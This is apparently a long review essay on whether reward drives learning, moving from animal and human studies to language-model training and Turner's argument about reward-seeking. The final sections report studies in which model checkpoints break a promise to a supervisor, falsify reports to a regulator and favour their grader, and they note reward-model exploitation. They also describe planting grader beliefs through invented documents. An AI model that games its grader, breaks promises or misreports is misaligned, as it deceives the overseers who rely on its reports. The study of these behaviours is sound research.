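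Even the 61% may be too high. Hare and Feher da Silva (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, found that people given more detailed instructions mostly planned, with little sign of simple model-free learning. They explain in *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* that someone who plans with a mistaken idea of the task can seem to be combining planning with habit, and that volunteers often misunderstand the task.

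A planner can learn which character leads to which screen just by watching. Money plays no part in that learning, but the planner's goal is still to get money, so it aims at reward more clearly than a model-free learner does.

### Working memory and habit

Many reward tasks need no map, because people only have to learn which button is right. Researchers usually explain performance in these tasks with model-free learning. Anne Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, argues that much of this performance comes from habit and working memory, neither of which learns values in the standard way.

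In Collins's task, people see one picture at a time, press one of three keys, and learn whether they were correct. Each block has between two and six pictures, and each picture appears 10 to 15 times. With two pictures, people become almost perfect very quickly because they can hold the answers in working memory, but with six they improve gradually. Earlier models, including her own, attributed this gradual improvement to reinforcement learning taking over when working memory was full.

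Collins tested that explanation by looking at mistakes. Each picture has two wrong keys. If people learn from prediction errors, they should avoid a wrong key they have already tried, so their next mistake is more likely to be the other one. People showed this tendency when a block had few pictures, but in blocks of six it disappeared in four of the five datasets that included them. In two datasets, the mistakes people made late in large blocks were more often ones they had already made repeatedly.

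No combination of working memory and value learning that Collins tried could reproduce this pattern. The best model replaced value learning with a habit process that strengthens the link between a picture and whichever key the person presses:

strength ← strength + α(1 − strength)

The habit process strengthens a response each time the person makes it, whether the answer was right or wrong. On its own it performs at chance, because it only repeats what the person has done before. But working memory finds the right key often enough for the habit process to start repeating it. When Collins simulated a choice between two gambles, the habit process came to favour the better one even when working memory had only half the weight in each choice. This is closer to Thorndike's law of exercise than to value learning, though an experimenter could easily mistake it for the latter.

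The seven datasets covered 594 people, including children and patients with schizophrenia. In one of them the feedback was sometimes false, which should favour a process that averages over many outcomes, but a model combining working memory and habit still fitted best. Collins does not rule out value learning. A model that added it to the other two processes fitted less well but could reproduce the errors, and other tasks might reveal more of it. Her working-memory process also uses the feedback, so these people did learn from being told they were right or wrong, but she found no sign that they slowly built up an estimate of value.

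Other recent work also gives memory a larger role. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, replaced the fixed equations in standard models with small neural networks and fitted them to a large set of human choices. They found that the successful models needed separate memories of past events and could not rely on running predictions of reward alone. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* examines people choosing among four keys for points. The latest reward overwrote the value of the chosen key, while the values of the other keys drifted gradually towards the recent average.

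The best opposing evidence is that people learn from reward even when they know they should not. Ben-Artzi, Pereg and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior*, had people choose between two colours to win coins that were converted to real money. The computer randomly placed one colour on the left and the other on the right. Participants were told that the side made no difference, and they had to get a perfect score on a quiz about the rules before starting. Yet they were about 4 percentage points more likely to choose the same side again after a win than after a loss, even when the next trial offered two different colours. The effect persisted through three days of practice.

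A habit process like Collins's can't explain this, because it strengthens a choice whether the person wins or loses. Working memory could explain it if people just remembered which side had last paid, but the effect was stronger in people with less working memory. So people do seem to learn automatically from reward, though the effect was small in this task, and this learning cost them money.

### Language, imitation and instruction

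The behaviourist B. F. Skinner tried to explain speech by reinforcement in his 1957 book *Verbal Behavior*. In a 1959 review, Noam Chomsky argued that Skinner's term "reinforcement" had lost its laboratory meaning, and that children pick up much of their language by listening to adults and other children, without anyone carefully rewarding them. An immigrant's child, for example, may learn a second language in the street. Children also understand and produce sentences they have never met before, so no one can have rewarded them for those sentences.

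If being understood is a reward, as a behaviourist can argue, that would help to explain why children talk, but not why they end up talking grammatically. English-speaking children often say "goed" for a while, although they rarely hear it from adults, so they seem to have extracted a rule from what they have heard. Adults understand "goed", so if being understood were all that mattered, children would have little reason to switch to "went". According to Jensen, textbooks are wrong to say that Skinner thought reinforcement was necessary for all learning.

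Chomsky concluded that children must be born with a good deal of structure for learning language. It is harder to say how much of that structure is specific to language. Language models have no built-in grammar and learn it in pretraining by predicting text, though from far more words than a child hears. Innate structure also matters outside language. A foal can walk within hours of birth, before reward could have taught it much, and mice have the circuit for computing temporal differences before they are trained on any task. Animals inherit these abilities, which evolved by natural selection, rather than learning them.

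Sutton accepts that animals learn from experience but denies that they learn by being shown correct answers. When Patel suggested that children begin by imitating, Sutton replied that infants wave their hands and move their eyes around with no examples to copy. He said imitation is not a basic animal learning process. He treats school as an exception that comes late and that other animals, such as squirrels, learn without.

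He has a point about movements. A child who hears her mother say "ball" gets an example of the sound, but she has to find out by trying what to do with her tongue. Similarly, young songbirds memorise an adult's song and then practise until their own matches it, and dopamine signals errors in their singing. The bird finds the movements by trial and error, but it learns the target song by listening. That looks like a basic form of imitation, and it occurs in animals without schooling.

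Patel's counterexample was the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's account of seal hunting in the Arctic. A hunter has to make the bait, find the seal and prepare the meat so that it does not poison anyone. No one could work all of this out alone, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton agreed, but called this a small addition to trial-and-error and prediction learning. Copying may be a small part of a theory of what people share with squirrels, but it is central to explaining how people live in the Arctic. Prediction learning, which Sutton counts as basic, also works without reward, since an animal can correct a prediction by seeing what happens next.

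People can also skip much of the trial and error if someone explains the task. Hare and Feher da Silva greatly reduced the apparent influence of model-free learning in the two-step task with instructions that included stories about spacecraft visiting planets and magic carpets flying to mountains. But when Ben-Artzi and colleagues reanalysed data from 50 people who had heard such a story, they again found people learning about features that had nothing to do with the reward.

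### Active inference and the dark room

Some of the learning described so far happens without reward, but the choices still depend on it. Active inference, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others, describes both without reward. The agent has a model that gives each possible observation a probability, and it tries to avoid surprise, meaning observations to which the model gives a low probability. It can do this by changing its beliefs to fit what it observes, or by acting so that it observes what it expects.

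The obvious objection is that such an agent should find a dark, silent room and stay there, since nothing would surprise it, but animals do not live like this.

Friston's reply is that surprise depends on the kind of creature. A human being expects to be warm, fed and in company, so a long stay in a dark room would be very surprising. In current versions of the theory, these expectations take the form of preferred observations, and the agent scores each plan by

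expected log of the preferred probabilities + expected information gain

Suppose an agent's preferences assign a probability of 0.9 to being fed and 0.1 to being hungry. With natural logarithms, a dark room where it will certainly go hungry scores log 0.1, or −2.30. A kitchen with an even chance of food scores half of log 0.9 plus half of log 0.1, or −1.20, so the agent goes there. The second term gives it a reason to explore, since opening a cupboard that shows which of two equally likely places has the food adds log 2, or 0.69, to the score.

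The reply works, but only because "expect" has changed meaning. An agent that has starved in the dark for a week can predict hunger with near certainty, so hunger no longer surprises it in the ordinary sense. It leaves the room only if its preference for food stays fixed whatever it learns to predict. A fixed preference acts much like a reward. In the example, being fed scores 2.20 more than being hungry, and a reward function could assign the same difference.

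The theory still differs from simple reward maximisation: agents value information without needing an extra reward for it, and a single account covers both perception and action. The two can be hard to tell apart in laboratory tasks. *Active inference and the two-step task* applies the theory to people's choices in Daw's task, where the preferred outcome is the same as the reward in a reinforcement learning model.

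### Curiosity as a reward

Defenders of reward usually explain Tolman's rats by saying that exploring is itself rewarding. This claim is precise for artificial agents, because engineers can add a number to the reward whenever the agent meets something new or improves its predictions. Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues (*Agent-centric learning*, 2025) point out that an agent with such a bonus is still maximising a single reward number.

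Some theorists want to replace the bonus with empowerment, a measure of how much control an agent has over its future. An agent facing four doors to four different rooms has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment, but zero bits if all the doors lead to the same room. In a talk summarised in Sensorimotor AI's *RL Debates 6*, Tom Ringstrom described agents that plan by predicting where and when their skills will take them, and choose goals by empowerment. He attributed the panic of losing a passport to a sudden loss of possible futures, without any negative reward. But an agent that picks whatever gives it the most empowerment is still maximising a number, which Zhou and colleagues call an intrinsic reward in their version.

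The claim that curiosity is a reward for animals can be tested if researchers can identify the reward signal separately from the learning it is meant to explain. If novelty is rewarding, a rat should learn to press a lever just to see something new, and should give up some food to do so. Blocking the signal should stop both behaviours. Dopamine neurons respond to novel odours, so such a signal is plausible, but the response alone does not show that novelty reinforces anything. If the only evidence for the reward is that the rat learned a maze, "curiosity" is just another name for the learning, and no result could count against the claim.

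Even a real curiosity signal would explain only part of what Tolman's rats did. It could make a rat return to an unexplored alley, but a score of 0.3 for doing so contains no information about where the alley leads. The rat gets that from what it finds there. A simple rule for learning the map is

predicted chance of a place ← predicted chance + α × (outcome − predicted chance)

where the outcome is 1 if the rat arrives at that place and 0 if it does not. This is learning from prediction errors, but the errors are about places and the rule contains no reward.

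In one version of the curiosity theory, the reward is the improvement in these predictions. The predictions must improve before the rat is rewarded, so the reward cannot have caused that improvement, though it can lead the rat to places where it will learn more. Dopamine might still help build the map, since stimulating dopamine neurons can make rats associate a cue with another cue that has no value. Calling this reward learning because dopamine is involved would again be relabelling, unless the dopamine signal also marked the result as good.

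An experiment could separate these roles by silencing the proposed curiosity signal in two groups of rats, one free to explore a maze and the other carried through it. If the first group stopped exploring but the second still learned the layout, curiosity would be a reward for exploring, and rats would learn the layout by observing it.

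## How artificial agents are trained by reward

Engineers know what reward they gave an artificial agent and what else they built into it, so they can tell more easily than with an animal how much of an ability came from reward.

### From TD-Gammon to AlphaZero

Tesauro's backgammon program, TD-Gammon, played against itself, and its only reward was the result of each game. It used TD learning to train a neural network to estimate the chance of winning from any position, and it picked the move that led to the position with the best estimate. Tesauro built in the rules and a way of describing the board. Later versions also used features that backgammon experts consider important, and searched a little way ahead.

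Sutton told Patel that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, was in some sense TD-Gammon scaled up, with a new way of searching ahead. AlphaGo first learned to imitate the moves of human players. It then improved by playing against itself, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Its successor, AlphaZero, used the same kind of reward but no human games, and learned Go, chess and shogi starting from random play. Its engineers still built in the search method and the rules of each game, so it could work out the position that would follow any move. Sutton, who plays chess, admired how patiently AlphaZero gives up pieces for a better position. Its reward depended only on the results of games, so it must have learned from those results what pieces and positions were worth.

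Self-play can begin with players that move at random, because even a random game of Go produces a winner and so gives the program a result to learn from. A program that wrote random text would almost never prove a theorem, so rewarding it for proofs would teach it nothing. Language models therefore begin with another kind of learning.

### Pretraining and rewards for language models

In pretraining, a language model reads text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then changes the model's weights, the adjustable numbers in its network, to make the actual next token more probable. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a base model that learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, which contained a lot of mathematics and code, including many answers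 that OpenAI's models had written.

A pretrained model continues text, which is not the same as answering questions well. Developers usually train it next on examples of good answers, and then by reward. In one method, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to score the preferred answer higher. The usual formula is

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

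so a lead of one point means a 73% chance that people will prefer A. The language model then practises answering, with this score as its reward. The score is only an estimate of human approval, and training can exploit its mistakes. It may not even come from people. For one of its reward models, DeepSeek had another of its language models judge the answers, and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner.

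For some tasks, a program can check the answer directly, by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or running code against tests. Developers call rewards based on such checks verifiable rewards. They are harder to exploit, but they do not exist for tasks such as writing a good essay.

### One step of learning from reward

A language model's policy is the set of probabilities it gives to the next token. Developers train it by policy gradients, a family of methods that change the policy directly. The model writes several answers to a question, a checker scores them, and each answer contributes to the update:

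change in weights ∝ advantage × direction that makes this answer more likely

The advantage measures how much better the answer did than expected. In the version that DeepSeek used, it is

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are right. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the right answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely.

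A simplified policy with only two options, "right" and "wrong", shows the size of the effect. It chooses "right" with a probability of 25% and "wrong" with a probability of 75%, and it stores a preference for each, as the actor did in the T-shaped maze. Averaged over the eight answers, the update raises the preference for "right" by 0.433 times the learning rate and lowers the preference for "wrong" by the same amount. With a learning rate of 0.5, the chance of a right answer rises from 25% to about 34% in one update.

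The advantage is a rescaled prediction error. The group's mean reward replaces the critic's estimate, so DeepSeek did not need a separate network to estimate value. But the method assigns credit crudely, because every token in a right answer gets the same advantage, including any mistakes that the model corrected along the way. If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

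### DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI's o1 had already used this kind of training in 2024, but DeepSeek-R1 was the first open demonstration of how much it could achieve. DeepSeek started with an experimental model, R1-Zero, which it trained by reward directly after pretraining, without any example answers. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct result and one for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers. DeepSeek avoided reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found that the model being trained learns to exploit them during large-scale training.

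In each of 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. Its accuracy on problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised this to 86.7%, well above the average human competitor. Its answers also grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, although it was not directly rewarded for length or checking. At one point in training, it began to use the word "wait" far more often.

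R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek trained R1 by alternating between examples and reward. It first trained the model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, then by reward, with a bonus for staying in one language. This bonus slightly reduced performance. Next, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), DeepSeek trained the model on about 800,000 examples, which combined the model's own best answers with material on other subjects. A last stage of reward training added scores for helpfulness and safety, but only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training on those scores led the model to exploit them.

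The first set of examples cut the AIME score from 77.9% to 59.0%, and later stages brought it to 79.8%. Reward improved whatever the developers scored, and its final stage raised the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of which answers users would prefer, from 62.1% to 87.6% while barely changing the mathematics score.

Language models in 2026 still combine pretraining, examples and reward. Many developers also add mid-training, in which the model continues to predict text, but from a narrower and better selection. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes reward for reasoning as central to the systems of 2024–2026, and covers rewards for individual reasoning steps as well as final answers. A few products keep learning after release. Khurram Javed says in Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that the company Cursor updates two of its coding models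 with data from many users.

### Does reward create abilities or draw them out?

R1-Zero's improvement could mean that reward taught it new ways to reason, or that pretraining had already supplied them and reward made the model use them more often. Yue, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is right. They reasoned that if a pretrained model can solve a problem in 128 attempts, it had the ability before reward training.

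The reward-trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the pretrained models caught up and overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a pretrained model with 32 billion parameters led its reward-trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. The researchers read the pretrained model's answers to the hardest problems it had solved in one set and found at least one with sound reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems, so lucky guesses do not explain the pretrained models' gains.

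Training can make a model more likely to solve a problem in one attempt, on average, but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts. Suppose a model solves problem A on 10% of attempts and problem B on 1%, and training changes these figures to 60% and 0%. The average chance of solving a problem in one attempt rises from 5.5% to 30%. But the average chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts falls from about 86% to 50%, because the model usually solved B within 128 attempts before training and now never does.

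Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found that a small share of token choices accounted for most of what a small model gained from reward training. The training had raised the model's accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The team had the pretrained model write the answers, but used the reward-trained model's token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This affected about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the pretrained model begin with "Alright", the reward-trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% of the gain on its own.

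This fits the view that reward draws out existing abilities, but those 4% of tokens may account for much more than 4% of the skill. A chess novice who gets a master's advice on one move in 25 might play far better, and that advice would depend on everything the master knows. When the team used the pretrained model's top choice at those points instead, most of the benefit after the opening word disappeared. Inserting words such as "Wait" by fixed rules did not reproduce the benefit either. The reward-trained model had learned which choices to make at which points, and the pretrained model did not reliably make them by itself.

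Others argue that better use of old skills can amount to a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) proposes that reward improves a model's performance on each step of a task until it can complete chains of reasoning that it could not produce before. The arithmetic makes this plausible. A model that gets each step right half the time solves a ten-step problem about once in a thousand attempts. At 90% per step, it succeeds on 35% of attempts without having learned any new step.

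The best evidence comes from models whose pretraining the researchers controlled completely. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained small models on artificial word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then rewarded them on problems of various lengths. On problems of familiar length, reward made the models more likely to succeed on the first attempt but not more likely to succeed at least once in 128 attempts, as Yue and colleagues had found. But training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could sometimes solve, raised the 128-attempt success rate on longer problems too, by up to 42%. Training on problems that were far too hard for the models did not produce such gains.

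As the worked step shows, difficulty matters so much because a question that the model always gets right or always gets wrong produces no advantage. The model can learn only from questions in between. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) concludes that the hardest problems need some outside structure before reward can help.

Pretraining also has to include some examples to build on. In the same controlled experiments, the models could not apply their skills to problems with a new setting (say, a school instead of a zoo) if such problems made up none or only 0.1% of the pretraining data. They could when the share was 1%, even though those examples were of the simplest type.

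Experiments have given conflicting results on what a model must already have learned before reward can teach it to combine skills. *OMEGA* (2025) used reward to train models on separate mathematical skills. The models often scored above 69% on each skill but usually failed problems that required two of them together, and they scored close to zero on most problems that called for a new strategy. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model trained by reward learned to solve problems with chains of three to five parts only if it had first seen examples of two-part problems. Without these examples it made no progress, even though it had all the separate skills. The paper acknowledges that this conflicts with an earlier study by Yuan and colleagues, in which reward taught models to combine skills they already had.

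The choice of which tasks to reward may explain part of the conflict. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) compared models trained on single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, with models trained on tasks combining several. Training on the operations separately was not enough for models to learn to combine them, while training on the combined tasks taught both. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, also found that models trained only by reward could generalise beyond their training problems in Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. They argue that pass@k misses much of what such models learn.

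Reward can extend what a language model can do, but only from a base that the model acquired mostly without reward. Tolman's rats similarly learned much of the maze before food gave them a reason to show it. AlphaZero needed no such base and built its skill from random play. It could use the rules of each game to generate and score as many games as it needed, and language models have nothing comparable for most of what people ask them.

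### Sutton's objection to language models

Sutton thinks pretraining is the wrong place to start. He told Patel that language models learn what a person would say, not what will happen in the world. He also thinks they have no goal, so nothing makes one reply better than another: "There's no right thing to say." In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward, so an agent can test what it believes. Without such a test, Sutton argues, what a model gets from pretraining cannot count as prior knowledge, because there is no truth for it to be a first guess about.

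Much of this is fair as a description of pretraining alone, but reward training changes the situation. R1-Zero had a right answer to find, and the tokens it wrote determined what it had to work with next. When Patel pointed out that models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton agreed that a model can have the goal of finding a proof. But he compared mathematics to planning with known rules, and said that agents have to learn about the physical world from the consequences of their actions.

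By Sutton's own earlier test, a system has a goal if an observer finds it useful to think of it as having one. A model that tries one proof, finds an error and starts again passes this test. This doesn't show whether the model aims at the reward that trained it, because in this case solving the problem also earns the reward.

In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel calls imitation "just short horizon RL", because the model guesses one token and is rewarded according to how well it predicted the real one. This is partly right mathematically. Suppose the model gives the real next token a probability p. If it had to guess a token and got a reward of 1 for a match, the average update would point in the same direction as in pretraining but be only p times as large. For a token with a probability of 0.001, the update would be a thousandth of the size, because the model would hardly ever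 guess that token. Pretraining is much faster because it gives the model the right answer instead of only scoring its guess. That also makes pretraining a useful starting point, and Patel is right that nobody could have trained a model to win Olympiad medals by reward from scratch.

Sutton replies to this with the history of AI. He says people who build in human knowledge get attached to it, and methods that learn from experience eventually overtake theirs. AlphaZero did surpass AlphaGo. Patel answers that AlphaGo was already better than any human player, so starting from human games had not stopped it from reaching that level. He compares pretraining data to fossil fuels, which will run out but helped to build what comes next.

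The two are closer on what happens after training. In the 2026 podcast, Sutton objected that a language model talks to people all day but "the weights never change". Javed accepted Cursor's models as exceptions but thought their method inefficient, because it pools data from many users and cannot teach one person's copy something specific. Updating a model on one example at a time tends to damage what it already knows. Sutton believes better algorithms can prevent this, partly by giving each weight its own learning rate.

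Patel agrees that current models lack continual learning and learn very little from each attempt. A right-or-wrong score carries at most one bit of information, though the answer it scores may be tens of thousands of tokens long. Models can already learn within a conversation without changing their weights, and he suggests that this ability might be extended to make up for the lack. Animals do learn continually, so the difference is real, but it is a poor reason to deny that a model has goals, because a person with amnesia who cannot form new memories still has them.

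### "Value" and "dopamine" units in language models

Reward-trained models may also contain something that resembles the brain's reward system. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou looked for it in models that solve mathematics problems (*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, 2026). A language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, which it revises layer by layer. Xu and colleagues call each position in the list a neuron, though "unit" is less misleading.

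They trained a small separate network, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether the model would answer correctly. The probe did about as well when limited to less than 1% of the units, which the team named value neurons. Even before the model began to answer, these units predicted success better on average than the model's own stated confidence did. The predictions were far from perfect, and for one of the four models, question length was a better predictor.

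The team looked for "dopamine neurons" by estimating value at the end of each paragraph of an answer, having the model continue from there several times. If two of eight continuations succeed before a paragraph and six of eight succeed after it, value rises from 0.25 to 0.75, a TD error of about +0.5. A small set of units carried information about these errors. In the examples shown, one unit's activity peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a mistake. However, the correlation between the probe's predictions and the errors averaged only 0.28 across all layers of one model.

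Xu and colleagues then silenced the top 1% of value units in one layer at a time and tested the model on 500 mathematics problems. Its normal accuracy was 75.2%.

| Layer | Accuracy with value units silenced | Accuracy with random units silenced |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% |
| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% |

The model clearly needs these units for mathematics, but perhaps not because they represent value. In layer 2, silencing them hardly affected the recall of facts, which suggests they do something specific to reasoning. However, a small disturbance has more chances to cause an error in a long calculation than in recalling a fact. The team also reported the factual test only for layer 2, where silencing the units had done the least damage to mathematics.

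Xu and colleagues call these experiments preliminary. They note that a probe trained on different answers might select different units, and that some of the selected units may matter only because their activity is unusually large. They did not test models with more than 32 billion parameters, or tasks without a checkable reward. They also stress that "value" and "dopamine" are analogies for what the units compute, and do not imply that the units match types of brain cell.

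Reward training does not seem to have created the value units. The top 1% of units in a pretrained model overlapped by 28–29% with those in two reward-trained versions of it, compared with 0.5% expected by chance. A model that has learned to predict text about mathematics may already represent how well a solution is going.

The most important difference from dopamine is that dopamine bursts change synapses, while a peak in one of these units changes no weights. The weights stay fixed while the model answers, and during training a separate program calculates the changes from the checker's scores, without reference to the units. In this respect the closest counterpart to dopamine is the advantage (+1.73 or −0.58 in the worked step), which the training program computes outside the model.

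## Whether agents trained by reward come to pursue it

Training uses reward to adjust a language model's weights, but the model never receives its score as input. In a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that a capable agent trained by reward will not necessarily pursue reward.

### Turner's argument

Turner's main point is that reward strengthens whatever computation led up to it, and that computation need not be about reward. He imagined a trainer who presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Just before each press, the robot's network has been recognising rubbish and guiding an arm towards it, so the press makes the robot more inclined to do those things.

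If the robot later works out what the button does, it could press the button itself, but it has no obvious reason to. It judges plans by the preferences that training gave it, and those are about rubbish. It can also foresee that pressing the button would strengthen the habit of pressing it, which would leave more rubbish on the floor. A parent who turns down the pleasure machine can reason the same way.

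The robot's choices also limit what training can teach it. Reward strengthens only behavior the agent has tried, so a robot that never presses the button won't learn to seek it.

### The agent that ran right

An agent trained by reward can learn a goal that differs from the reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a simple game-playing agent as a famous case of right behaviour for the wrong reason. The agent was rewarded for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run right. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, the agent often ran straight past it to the end.

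In the training levels, running right and seeking the coin earned the same reward, so the reward provided no basis for learning one rather than the other. If the coin had been out of the runner's path in one level out of ten, running right would have earned an average of 0.9 per level and seeking the coin 1, and that difference could have trained the agent to seek the coin.

The agent learned from reward but did not aim at it, or even at the coin, in either the training levels or the new ones. Someone who watched only the training levels could have described it as maximising reward, but that description fails in the new levels.

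When several goals would earn the same reward, the reward alone can't determine which one the agent learns. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on one or more tasks in sequence, using more than 100 different training histories, and tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that salient features, the ones that stand out, drive how the agents' behaviour generalises. The goal an agent learns therefore depends on which features of its surroundings it readily picks up, as well as on the reward.

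### Replies to Turner

Engineers build some agents to aim at reward. Such an agent can predict how much reward each plan would bring and choose the one that would bring the most. Turner's argument applies to methods such as policy gradients, in which reward only updates the weights.

Another reply defends the textbook statement that a reinforcement learning agent's job is to maximise reward, on the grounds that engineers use these training methods because the resulting agents get a lot of reward, and would look for other methods if they didn't. The claim about engineers is true, but it only supports describing a well-trained agent as maximising reward. It doesn't show that the agent pursues reward, since the agent that ran right also got plenty of reward in training.

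A more serious reply starts from Turner's premise that reward strengthens whatever led up to it. Reward will then also strengthen thoughts about reward, provided that the agent has such thoughts and they help. The agent that ran right presumably had none. But a language model has been trained on a lot of text about how developers train language models, and it can use this to predict what the program that checks its answer will probably test. Such predictions could help with code, essays and mathematics, whereas a trick for sorting lists helps only with sorting lists. Training could therefore strengthen the habit of making them until the model aims at a high score in general.

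Developers would find reward-seeking hard to correct. Moving the coin exposes an agent that has only learned to run right. But Højmark and colleagues point out that a model which correctly guesses what will score well gets full reward on every task. Adding more varied tasks would therefore produce no errors for training to penalise.

### Giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, looked for this kind of aim in real models. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. A model can be more reward-seeking on some tasks than on others. The definition also covers a model that seeks the grader's approval only as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes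 to its weights.

This is close to aiming at reward, but it is hard to observe because a model that pursues its grader's approval usually behaves like one that pursues what its developers intend. Their behaviour differs when their beliefs about the grader change, so the team measured how much a model's behaviour depends on those beliefs.

Simply telling a model in the prompt what its grader likes doesn't work well, because the model may not believe the claim or may recognise that it is being tested. In one transcript, a model decided to side with users over the grader because it thought graders would reward this.

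Instead, the team trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers. For one copy, the documents described a world in which the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones. For the other copy, the preferences were the other way round. No document described a model acting on these preferences, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. The measure is then

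gap = rate of double quotes when the grader prefers them − rate when the grader prefers single quotes

A positive gap means that the model favors the grader's preference. The documents had to include someone who disagreed with the grader because a model that learned only the grader's preference might assume that users shared it and follow it to please them.

Højmark and colleagues tested the method on three models, which they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model was trying to please. But on three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to its training, because the original model already favoured the grader and this one had learned its role least well. That explanation is plausible, but it makes the check less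 convincing for users than for the grader or OpenAI's leadership.

### A promise to a supervisor

The team then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved stages, of OpenAI's o3 from a single run of reward training. OpenAI had given these checkpoints no safety training, so the results do not describe the released o3. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints favored the grader more, whether the documents set it against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. When the documents set two of those rivals against each other, the degree to which the checkpoints favored one over the other changed comparatively little. Two of the four main sets of tasks showed a strong shift toward the grader, and the other two gave mixed results.

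Quotation marks don't matter much, but honesty does. In another test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain file-editing tool, and then has to choose between keeping its word and finishing a coding task. One copy learned from the documents that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. The table gives how often they broke the promise:

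| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in reward training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reward training | 87% | 9% |

The odds of breaking the promise were about 68 times as high under the first belief as under the second for the late checkpoint, and about twice as high for the early one. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator.

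The late checkpoint had broken the promise about as often before it learned from the documents, so the figure of 87% does not mean that they made it dishonest. Its behaviour changed when it came to believe that the grader rewards honesty. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, perhaps because both mention honesty often. The difference between the two copies is therefore better evidence of reward-seeking than either figure alone.

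Later checkpoints might also be better at absorbing documents, or might reason for longer and so be more likely to remember them. Højmark and colleagues examined these and other explanations and found that none adequately accounted for the rise. The changes were also smaller in conflicts that did not involve the grader, which is evidence against a general improvement in absorbing documents. The team could not rule out an unnoticed difference in how the documents presented the grader and its rivals.

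In a course project titled *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate this result on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reward training. The effect did not appear, so reward training does not always produce a measurable tendency to please the grader. Olmo may have had too little reward training, or may be less able to reason about how it is graded, but the failed replication cannot show which.

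Training a model to cheat on tests seems to increase this tendency. Højmark and colleagues also studied versions of two open models that other researchers had trained to cheat. On one coding-style choice, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gaps were 15 and 2.

Some evidence also comes from inside models. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found internal signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, counteracting the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered the reward it earned in training. Showing that a model aims at reward requires this kind of evidence, because the representation helped produce the behaviour.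 The "value neurons" in language models are weaker evidence, since a model can track whether its solution is going well without representing a grader.

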